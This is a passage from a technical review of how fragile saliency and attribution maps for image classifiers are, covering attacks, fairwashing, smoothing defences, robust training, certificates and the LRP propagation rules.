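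The main experiment used VGG-16 and 100 images for each of six attribution methods. In each run, two photographs were chosen at random and one was altered to try to give it the other's map, so that a picture of a dog might get the map of a cat. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets for all six methods. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the outputs was around $10^{-3}$. Three other convolutional architectures gave comparable results.

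The six methods were the plain gradient, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU), pattern attribution (which combines the weights with patterns learned from data) and LRP. For LRP, Dombrowski and colleagues used the z+ rule, which passes relevance back only through positive contributions, in every layer except the first. LRP-gamma approaches the z+ rule as gamma grows, if the activations are non-negative. Strongly favouring positive contributions can make a map smoother, but it did not stop an attacker from imposing a different one.

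The attack was not tested at moderate values of gamma, but there is little reason to expect those to be safe. Plain proportional division reproduces gradient × input in bias-free ReLU networks, and the attack also worked on gradient × input, so both ends of the range are open to manipulation. Many small coordinated changes to the input can add up in a network's activations and alter any map computed from them.

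### Curvature and the limits of manipulation

All inputs that give the same output $f(x) = c$ form a surface in the input space, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to that surface. If the direction of the gradient changes while the output stays fixed, the surface must bend. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to bound the change in the normalised gradient, $n(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. For two inputs $p$ and $p_0$ on the same surface of a softplus network, they proved that

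$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p, p_0)$$

Here $d(p, p_0)$ is the length of the shortest path between the two inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the weights and on the smallest gradient in the neighbourhood, which must be above zero.

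The two-unit model can be used to check the first inequality. With its two weighted sums as coordinates, the points with output 1 lie on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$, which has a curvature of about 0.71. The path along the circle from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.2) has length 0.91. By the theorem, the normalised gradient can change by at most 0.64 along this path, and it actually changes by 0.63. The path's length doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but spreading it over more pixels makes the change to each one smaller.

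The second inequality comes from the shape of the softplus. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 over an input range about $1/\beta$ wide, so its second derivative is at most proportional to $\beta$. This bounds the Hessian of the whole network by a constant times $\beta$. Dividing that bound by the length of the gradient bounds the curvature, and adding up the changes in the gradient's direction along the path gives the inequality.

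A ReLU network corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, for which the theorem gives no guarantee. The kinks of the ReLU appear as sharp edges on the surface, where the direction of the gradient jumps. The result suggests a defence called β-smoothing, which computes the map with a small $\beta$.

The theorem only sets an upper limit on how much the explanation can change, so it does not prove that a manipulation exists. The limit may also be very loose in a deep network, because $C$ contains products of the weight norms of all layers. The theorem covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expect a similar result for propagation methods, because their attacks and defences worked in much the same way on LRP, but they left the proof to future work.

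### Changing the model and leaving the data alone

The owner of a model may have a motive to mislead, and can alter the network instead of the input. The simplest example in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* is a bank whose model scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender (+1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income, and so discriminates heavily against women.

The bank now adds taxes as a third feature. If taxes are always 40% of income, then 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to its formula without affecting anyone's score. For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, gradient × input gives:

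| Model | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered | 0.9 | 400.1 | −400 | 1 |

The altered model discriminates exactly as before, but gender now looks negligible in the explanation. In this example, the alteration is detectable because two scores around 400 nearly cancel to explain an output of 1, which is a sign of an unstable map. A subtler alteration may not produce such large scores.

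Images leave much more room for this. Suppose realistic images lie on a surface with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ pixel values. Training determines the gradient only in the $d$ directions along that surface, and the model's owner can set it in the others. The paper proves that, after suitable rescaling, the altered gradient can match any target map with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$. The same holds for gradient × input and LRP-epsilon. If $d$ is much smaller than $D$, as researchers generally assume for images, the owner can manipulate almost the entire map.

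The researchers retrained image classifiers so that every explanation map would show the number 42. On the test images, the maps reached a structural similarity of around 0.8 with the target, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the mean squared difference between the outputs of the original and retrained models was around $10^{-3}$. A single retrained network produced manipulated maps for the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. LRP with the z+ rule was also vulnerable.

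As a defence, the paper keeps only the part of the map that points along the data surface. This also makes maps less noisy, which suggests that some of the ordinary noise comes from directions that training did not constrain. Finding the directions along the data surface is difficult. It took about 48 hours on four GPUs for CIFAR-10 and would be harder for ImageNet.

In a related test, *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) adds a constant to every input and adjusts the biases in the first layer so that the predictions stay the same. For example, at $x = 0.5$, the model $f(x) = 2x$ has an output of 1 and a gradient × input score of 1. If we subtract 1 from every input and change the model to $2x + 2$, the output at the new input of −0.5 is still 1, but the score is −1.

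Kindermans and colleagues shifted a digit classifier's input pixels from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0 without changing its predictions. The plain gradient stayed the same, but the maps from gradient × input, LRP with proportional division and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline changed. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave the same map, because the value for black shifts with the image, but its map changed when they added a checkered pattern instead of a uniform constant. They could also design a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map for a digit.

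This test shows that the output of any method that multiplies by the input depends on which value counts as zero, so maps are only comparable if the inputs use the same encoding. The test has little to do with noise, since the plain gradient passes it and LRP fails.

### Tests on newer architectures

Most of these experiments used older convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and exchange information between them through attention, may behave differently. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained a 50-layer residual network and the transformer ViT-B/16 on a small set of photographs. They then searched for the largest change in the direction of the gradient map, with a penalty for changing the predictions. On their scale, 0 means no change and 2 means a complete reversal.

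The residual network averaged 0.61, a turn of about 36 degrees, and the transformer averaged 0.11, or about 6 degrees. The spread was almost as large as the averages, and the transformer was also less accurate (67% against 77%). It used ReLUs in place of its usual smoother activation, so that activation cannot explain its lower score.

Results on pretrained networks do not clearly confirm this advantage. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked three attribution methods on an 18-layer residual network and ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet, and found that the two networks' maps changed in similar ways. Confidence in the original class changed by less than 5% on average, except at high attack strengths. Maps that do not use gradients are also vulnerable. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) studied CLIP, a model that links images to captions. They redirected maps based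 on the similarity between image patches and text without changing the model's predictions.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, was one of the consistently stable methods, but it was poor at locating the object. Its formula does not contain the class output, so it gives the same map whichever class one wants to explain, and its stability is therefore little reason to prefer it.

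A map that withstands known attacks may still change under a stronger one. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) computes guarantees that a pixel's importance will not change for any input change within a given radius. It averages over noisy copies of the image, so the guarantees apply to the averaged map. LRP and RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the output, had the highest share of guaranteed pixels at the input layer. Gradient-based methods did poorly on convolutional networks and on the transformer ViT-B/16, where LRP was not tested.

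This favours LRP over gradients. It is compatible with the successful attacks on LRP because the radii, which measure the total length of the change, are so small, ranging from 0.10 to 0.22. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 8 brightness levels is a change of length 12, more than 50 times the largest radius.

### Whether the map or the network is at fault

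Ghorbani and colleagues point out that an attribution method can work correctly even when its maps are fragile. The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each input, before and after the attack. If the two maps differ, the network itself responds differently to small changes around the two images.

There is good evidence that the network contributes. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same residual network with a larger learning rate, its score fell from 0.61 to 0.10 and its accuracy rose. Both tests used the same attribution method, so the improvement must have come from the network.

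Even a correct gradient can be a poor guide to which features the prediction depends on. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, gradient × input gives $x_1$ a score of 1.01 at the input (1.01, 1.00) and 0 at (1.00, 1.01). Yet setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.01 at the first input and by nothing at the second, so the score changes far more than the effect of removing the feature. Much of the instability here comes from using a derivative at a single point to describe the role of a whole feature.

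The attacks on images also suggest that the problem lies partly in the explanation method. Integrated Gradients was harder to attack than the plain gradient on the same network. Dombrowski and colleagues could recover the original map from a manipulated image by softening the activations only for the explanation, leaving the predicting network unchanged. In the bank example, the gradient correctly describes what would happen if income changed and taxes did not, but no applicant is ever in that position.

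### When a shift of a few pixels counts as a total change

Another objection concerns the measurement. If every high-scoring pixel moves one place to the right, the top-k overlap can fall to nearly zero even though the heatmap looks the same. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, therefore also count a pixel as matched if it lies close to one of the top pixels in the other map. They applied random noise to around 500 ImageNet images, compared the top pixels before and after on a 50-layer residual network, and allowed a distance of three pixels horizontally and vertically:

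| Method | Exact overlap | Overlap within three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Gradient × input | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The tolerant measure is much easier to satisfy by chance, so these increases are less impressive than they look. A distance of three pixels gives each top pixel a 7 × 7 window (49 pixels), so the windows of 1,000 top pixels can cover up to 49,000 of the 51,529 pixels in a 227 × 227 image. If the top pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 61% of the image, and two unrelated maps could reach an overlap of 0.61, compared with 0.02 under exact matching.

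Windows around the top pixels cover less of the image when those pixels are clustered, so the overlap expected by chance differs from one map to the next. On handwritten digits, Kamath and colleagues used the attack that lowers the scores of the highest-ranked pixels and compared the top 100 before and after. Counting pixels up to one pixel apart as matches raised the overlap from around 0.4 to above 0.9, but 100 windows of that size could cover the entire image, which has only 784 pixels.

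LRP has the lowest overlap in both columns, which seems to conflict with the idea that relevance propagation is more stable than the gradient. However, the table's only reference for the method is the original LRP paper from 2015, which predates the gamma rule. The result is therefore a reason not to treat LRP as a single method, but it is not evidence for or against LRP-gamma.

Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after noise or an attack. They report that 70% of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure. This figure is hard to interpret because they counted an answer as agreement even if the participant found the two maps dissimilar, as long as both seemed related to the image.

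The objection weakens the finding that random noise displaces more than 70% of the top pixels, and Ghorbani and colleagues themselves saw that the overall shape of the maps survived such noise. It applies much less to targeted attacks. An attack that moves the high scores from a truck to a cloud shifts them by more than a few pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues measured how closely the whole map matched its target, rather than top-k overlap, and a map copied from a picture of a cat is a wrong explanation for a picture of a dog however much pixel displacement is tolerated.

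## Smoothing gradients by averaging, softer activations or training

If the derivative at a single point is erratic, an obvious remedy is to average it over many nearby points. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed along with their explanation of the noise, adds random noise $\eta_i$ to the input $n$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{R}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(x + \eta_i), \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

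The averaged maps can come from any attribution method. Each copy needs its own backward pass, so SmoothGrad with the usual 10 to 50 copies takes 10 to 50 times as much computation as a single gradient. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change in the maps beyond 50 copies.

### What averaging removes

A one-dimensional function with a gentle slope and small, sharp teeth shows the effect. Take the tent network with ten copies, $T_{10}$, which has a slope of ±1,024, shrink it to a hundredth of its height and add it to a straight line:

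$$f(x) = x + \frac{T_{10}(x)}{100}$$

Between 0 and 1, the output never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but the slope alternates between 11.24 and −9.24. At $x = 0.3$ the slope is −9.24, which wrongly suggests that larger values of $x$ give smaller outputs.

The average slope over an interval is the change in output divided by the interval's length. From 0.25 to 0.35 the output rises from 0.25 to 0.354, so the average slope is 1.04. However steep the teeth are, they can change the difference in output by at most 0.01, and therefore the average slope by at most 0.1. A wider interval would reduce their effect further, but it would also blur real bends in the function.

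SmoothGrad only estimates this average from random samples. In the example, each sample gives 11.24 or −9.24 with about equal probability, so the mean of 50 samples has a standard error of 1.45, more than the slope of 1 it is meant to estimate. The error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes four times as many backward passes.

For the plain gradient, averaging the derivatives is the same as differentiating the average:

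$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\eta)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\eta)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average output over a neighbourhood of the input, rather than the gradient of the network itself. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient is about (0.53, 0.47) at (1.01, 1.00) and (0.47, 0.53) at (1.00, 1.01), whereas the plain gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The averaged gradient is a fairer account of two nearly tied features, but it no longer describes the function at the point itself. At (1.01, 1.00), its component for $x_2$ is about 0.47, even though a tiny change to $x_2$ has no effect on the output.

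The noise level $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Smilkov and colleagues express it as a percentage of the range of pixel values. They judged by eye that 10% to 20% gave the best maps, although the ideal level varied between images. They also compared their method with others by eye, on 200 images.

Noise of this size moves the samples far from the original image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 15% noise on a 224 × 224 colour image has a typical length of 58, almost five times the length of a change that shifts every value by 8 brightness levels. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that the recommended noise carries samples across the decision boundary and lowers accuracy significantly. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by picking up the steep slopes there. If so, the map partly describes images that the network would label differently.

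Some noisy copies are not valid images because the noise pushes pixels outside the allowed range. A black pixel, for example, becomes negative half of the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that such samples add further noise to the map. It measures the problem by the probability of leaving the valid range, which was about 12.6% in a simple experiment.

### Softer activations

β-smoothing, the defence that Dombrowski and colleagues derived from their curvature theorem, computes the map with every ReLU replaced by a softplus:

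$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big), \qquad \text{slope} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

When $z$ goes from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope rises from almost 0 to almost 1 if $\beta = 100$, but only from 0.475 to 0.525 if $\beta = 1$. This gentler change tightens the theorem's bound. Lowering $\beta$ from 100 to 1 would tighten it a hundredfold if the bound's other constant stayed the same, but that constant can also change with $\beta$.

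For a single neuron, β-smoothing and SmoothGrad are equivalent. The gradient of $\max(0, w^\top x)$ is $w$ if the neuron is on and zero if it is off, so averaging over noisy inputs gives $w$ times the probability that the neuron is on. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that for noise with the bell-shaped density

$$p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\epsilon/2} + e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\big)^2}$$

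this average equals the gradient of a softplus neuron with parameter $\beta/\|w\|$. The density is close to a normal distribution with a standard deviation a little under $2/\beta$, so a small $\beta$ corresponds to a lot of noise. β-smoothing gets the exact average from one forward and one backward pass.

The proof does not extend to deeper networks, although Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods gave similar-looking maps in them. One difference between the methods is that softplus also changes the activations. At $\beta = 1$, a neuron with an input of zero outputs 0.69 instead of 0, and these extra signals can accumulate from layer to layer. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained 50-layer residual network with softplus, its accuracy on ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level. With β-smoothing, the original network still makes the predictions,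 but if the softened copy can no longer classify images, its map is a doubtful explanation of the original. How far $\beta$ can fall before this happens will depend on the architecture. Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a value around 1, based mainly on VGG-16.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can search for an image that changes the smoothed map. Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 such attacks with $\beta = 0.8$. The resulting maps were mostly less similar to the attacker's target than without smoothing, and the changes to the images were about as visible or more visible. SmoothGrad with 10 copies gave comparable protection. The search ran for 500 steps against the β-smoothed gradient and 1,500 against the plain one, which may make smoothing look more effective than it is. Attacks on LRP ran for 1,500 steps with and without smoothing, and smoothing helped there too.

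### Adding noise to the weights

Bykov and colleagues' method, NoiseGrad, multiplies every weight of the network by a random factor close to 1, without changing the input, and averages the maps from several such networks. A neuron near its threshold will be on in some copies and off in others, so its contribution is smoothed much as it is in SmoothGrad. However, the explanation describes a family of similar networks instead of the one that made the prediction.

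NoiseGrad sets its noise level by increasing the noise until accuracy has lost about 5% of its lead over chance. A ten-class network with 90% accuracy would drop to 86%. Ten noisy copies of the network were enough in the paper's experiments. FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad and SmoothGrad at half the usual noise levels, and with ten noisy inputs for each of ten networks it needs 100 backward passes.

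They tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, so that the background carried no information about the class. Localisation is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall on the digit.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
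| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

In this test, averaging with FusionGrad reduced the maps' sensitivity to a fifth of the plain gradient's. Faithfulness hardly changed, with differences of at most 0.03 and a standard deviation of about 0.15.

### Training networks with smoother gradients

Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise to the training images makes the gradient maps cleaner, and that SmoothGrad improves them further. Other training methods target the gradient more directly. Adversarial training shows the network images altered to raise its error. A gradient penalty adds the squared length of the gradient to the quantity that training minimises:

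$$\mathcal{L}(x) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on an example and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Networks trained to resist attacks on their predictions tend to have gradient maps in which the outlines of the object are visible. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, traced this to what they call alignment, a measure of how closely the gradient resembles the image:

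$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}$$

For a linear classifier that decides by the sign of $w^\top x$, the alignment is exactly the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary. For the input (3, 4), weights of (1, 0) give a distance of 3, while weights of (3, 4) give 5, the largest possible value. So the linear classifier most robust on a given image is the one whose gradient looks like that image. For ReLU networks without biases, a similar identity links the margin between the top class and its closest competitor to the distance to the decision boundary estimated from a linear approximation.

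Etmann and colleagues then trained real networks with gradient penalties of different strengths. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary. On MNIST it rose at first and then levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, alignment and distance showed no visible correlation across images. The linear argument explains the average trend but not which images will get a clear map.

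Alignment is also a weak test of an explanation, since a map that copied the image would get the maximum score. Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, instead checked whether the maps locate the labelled object. They applied nine attribution methods to 12 ImageNet networks. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with methods that weight the last layer's activations or hide parts of the image. Adversarial training therefore seems to improve the gradient more than it makes the network easier to explain in general.

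Adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy, from 76% to 56% on ImageNet for a 50-layer residual network and by 11 to 21 percentage points for the other four architectures. AdvProp, which trains on both ordinary and adversarial images, kept accuracy at 77%. Its maps located objects better than those of the standard network but less well than those of the adversarially trained one.

Nourelahi and colleagues also found that deletion tests, a form of pixel-flipping, are misleading for such comparisons. The adversarially trained residual network had an average confidence of 0.56, compared with 0.89 for the standard one. Because the adversarially trained network's output curve starts lower, the area under the curve tends to be smaller whatever the map looks like. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88.

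Mehrpanah and colleagues found that networks can have smoother gradients without losing accuracy. They repeated their attack on gradient maps for networks trained in different ways on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity is again on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Change to the network | Residual network: accuracy | Residual network: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
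|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Softplus before training | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Softplus after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy but made training about four times slower. A larger learning rate did almost as well without slowing training. The paper's explanation is that training with large steps cannot settle where the error changes sharply with the weights, and that networks less sensitive to changes in their weights also tend to be less sensitive to changes in their inputs. The paper proves a version of this under idealised assumptions.

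These results are consistent with the large accuracy losses on ImageNet, because Imagenette is a much easier task. Adversarial training on Imagenette barely changed accuracy, even though it reduced the sensitivity by two-thirds. Whether a larger learning rate would help as much on full ImageNet remains untested.

The benefits often did not extend to maps made from a transformer's attention weights. These weights must sum to one, and a larger learning rate lets them concentrate on a few image patches. A small change to the input can then move most of the attention to different patches.

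Training can protect a map much better than averaging does. Two such training methods are TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and IGR, which trains the network specifically to keep its maps stable. In *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, Wang and Kong (2024) attacked both plain and averaged maps on CIFAR-10 and measured how many of the top pixels stayed the same.

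| Map | Standard training | TRADES | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Gradient, averaged | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients, averaged | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Averaging helped a little on the standard network and slightly hurt on the one trained with TRADES. The comparison puts averaging at a disadvantage because the noisy copies were at most 0.5 away from the original, whereas SmoothGrad's usual 15% noise would put them about 8 away if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Still, retraining doesn't help explain a network already in use, because it produces a different network whose predictions have their own explanations.

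### What certificates guarantee

Some researchers have looked for guarantees that cover every input change up to a given length. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) derived an early one for SmoothGrad-type maps. The guarantee was empty for two existing variants, which rescale or square the gradients. On ImageNet, it was useful only for a new variant that first reduces each noisy map to its top-ranked pixels. For this variant, it gives a minimum overlap between the top-k pixels of the maps before and after an attack.

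To certify single pixels, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* marks the top $K$% of pixels in each of 100 noisy maps and certifies a pixel as important if the estimated probability of a mark is reliably above a threshold $\tau$. It certifies unimportant pixels in the same way and makes no statement about the rest. Since shifting the centre of the noise slightly can change this probability only slightly, a certified pixel keeps its majority for any input change shorter than

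$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The default values $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$ give a radius of 0.15 × 0.67 = 0.10, with 99.9% confidence.

More noise or a stricter threshold would extend the radius, but fewer pixels would then be certified, and in input-layer gradient maps almost none are certified even at the default radius. A high share of certified pixels also does not make a map useful. In gradient maps computed at the last spatial layer of an 18-layer residual network, most pixels were certified, but the maps were nearly constant grids that located objects no better than chance.

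Wang and Kong's certificate is meant to cover larger changes. They average the map over a ball around the input and give a lower bound on the cosine similarity between the averaged maps before and after an attack. The bound relies on the balls around two nearby inputs overlapping, so that their averages share some samples. For a residual network on ImageNet, they report bounds of 0.26 to 0.30 for changes of length up to 0.5 and about 0.18 to 0.20 for changes up to 2. A cosine of 0.30 still allows the map to turn by 72 degrees.

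The bound also fails in a simple case. It is always positive, so it would rule out a complete reversal of the map. Two ReLU neurons can compute $f(x) = |x|$, and averaging its slope over a distance of 1 on either side gives 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and −0.5 at $x = -0.5$. The output is the same at both points, but the map has reversed, so the cosine is −1 although the formula gives a minimum of 0.45. The error comes from taking a sideways shift of the map as the worst case, which leaves out a shift straight backwards. Wang and Kong found no violation among 200,000 attacked MNIST images per setting, so their figures may describe how those attacks perform, but they are not guarantees.

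More recent work offers weaker or different guarantees. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, argue that earlier certificates need heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose probabilistic guarantees that work with any attribution method, and find that mild smoothing gives a better balance between accuracy and stability. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) considers an attacker who changes the prediction and tries to keep the explanation from revealing how. For classifiers that combine predictions from random subsets of the features, it guarantees that if the attacker alters no more than a fixed number of features, at least a certain number of them will appear among the top-ranked ones. This guarantee does not limit how much a map can change when the prediction stays the same.

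## How relevance propagation and the gamma rule work

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one backward pass, while averaging gradients takes many. Unlike retraining, it does not change the trained network. Its backward pass uses a different formula from backpropagation.

### The algorithm

1. Run the network on the input and store the activation of every neuron.
2. Choose the output to explain. Its relevance is its own score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. All other outputs get a relevance of zero.
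3. Divide the relevance of each neuron in the top layer among the neurons that feed it. Each neuron in the layer below adds up what it receives.
4. Repeat step 3 layer by layer until the relevance reaches the input features.

The propagation rule determines the division in step 3. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, give the typical form as

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

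Here $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the upper layer, and $z_{jk}$ measures how much neuron $j$ in the lower layer contributed to it. The fraction is neuron $j$'s share of $R_k$. For each upper neuron, these shares sum to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer if biases contribute nothing. Most of the rules below differ only in how they define $z_{jk}$.

### Near-cancellation and how the rules limit it

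LRP-0 is the simplest rule. It defines the contribution as the activation times the weight, $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

For example, a neuron without a bias might receive the activations (1, 1) through the weights (1, −0.9). The contributions are 1 and −0.9, so its own activation is 0.1. LRP-0 divides both contributions by 0.1, which gives the first input a share of 10 and the second a share of −9. These shares sum to 1, as they should, but LRP-0 turns every unit of relevance that reaches the neuron into 10 positive and 9 negative units.

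The shares are so large because the contributions nearly cancel. The denominator is their sum, which can be tiny even when the contributions are not. With a second weight of −0.99, the shares would be 100 and −99.

LRP-epsilon adds a small constant to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\epsilon + \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the shares in the example fall to 5 and −4.5. They sum to 0.5, so half of the neuron's relevance disappears. A neuron with an activation of 10 would lose only 1%. The rule therefore reduces the relevance passed back through barely active neurons, but it shrinks all of a neuron's shares by the same factor, so the ratio of positive to negative shares stays the same. If the sum in the denominator can be negative, as in a layer without ReLU, $\epsilon$ must have the same sign as that sum, or it could push the denominator towards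 zero.

LRP-gamma gives extra weight to positive contributions. With $w^+ = \max(0, w)$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}\,(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)}\, R_k$$

At $\gamma = 0.25$, the positive contribution in the example grows from 1 to 1.25 while the negative one stays at −0.9. The denominator is now 0.35 instead of 0.1, and the shares are 3.57 and −2.57. No relevance is lost. As $\gamma$ grows, the negative contributions matter less and less, and in the limit only the positive ones are left. This limit is the z+ rule. If $P_k$ is the sum of the positive contributions $a_j w_{jk}^+$ to neuron $k$, the rule reads

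$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}^+}{P_k}\, R_k$$

The alpha-beta rule handles positive and negative contributions separately. With $w^- = \min(0, w)$, and with $N_k$ for the sum of the negative contributions $a_j w_{jk}^-$, it is

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k \left(\alpha\, \frac{w_{jk}^+}{P_k} - \beta\, \frac{w_{jk}^-}{N_k}\right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z+ rule again. The table shows how each rule divides the relevance of the example neuron.

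| Rule | Share of first input | Share of second input | Sum of absolute shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 10 | −9 | 19 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.1 | 5 | −4.5 | 9.5 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 | 6.14 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 2.64 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| z+ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ and LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 1$ give similar shares in this table, but the similarity depends on the weights. If the second weight were −0.01, the second input would hardly affect the neuron, yet alpha-beta would still give shares of 2 and −1, because it assigns a fixed amount of negative relevance however weak the inhibition is. LRP-gamma would give 1.005 and −0.005.

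Different layers of one network can use different rules, a combination known as a composite. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend LRP-0 only for the very top layers, LRP-epsilon for the fully connected and uppermost convolutional layers, and LRP-gamma or alpha-beta for the convolutional layers below. They reason that stacked convolutions are so nonlinear that each pixel's separate positive or negative effect is hard to identify. Favouring positive contributions spreads relevance over a group of pixels that act together.

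For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Montavon and colleagues suggest starting with the z+ rule in every hidden layer because it has no parameter to set, though they find it somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers. The best rule varies between networks. They report that alpha-beta with $\alpha = 2$ worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet.

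### Why LRP-0 is as noisy as the gradient

LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input in a ReLU network without biases. To see this, write the relevance of each neuron as its activation times a factor, $R_k = a_k c_k$, and substitute this into the rule:

$$R_j = a_j \sum_k w_{jk}\, \frac{a_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, c_k$$

For an active neuron, the activation $a_k$ is exactly the sum in the denominator, so the fraction is 1. For an inactive neuron, $a_k$ is zero and so is the fraction. Dividing by $a_j$ leaves

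$$c_j = \sum_{k \text{ active}} w_{jk}\, c_k$$

This is the chain rule for a ReLU network. The relevance of the chosen output is its own score, so its factor is 1, which is also the derivative of the output with respect to itself. The factors therefore equal the derivatives all the way down, and each input feature gets

$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

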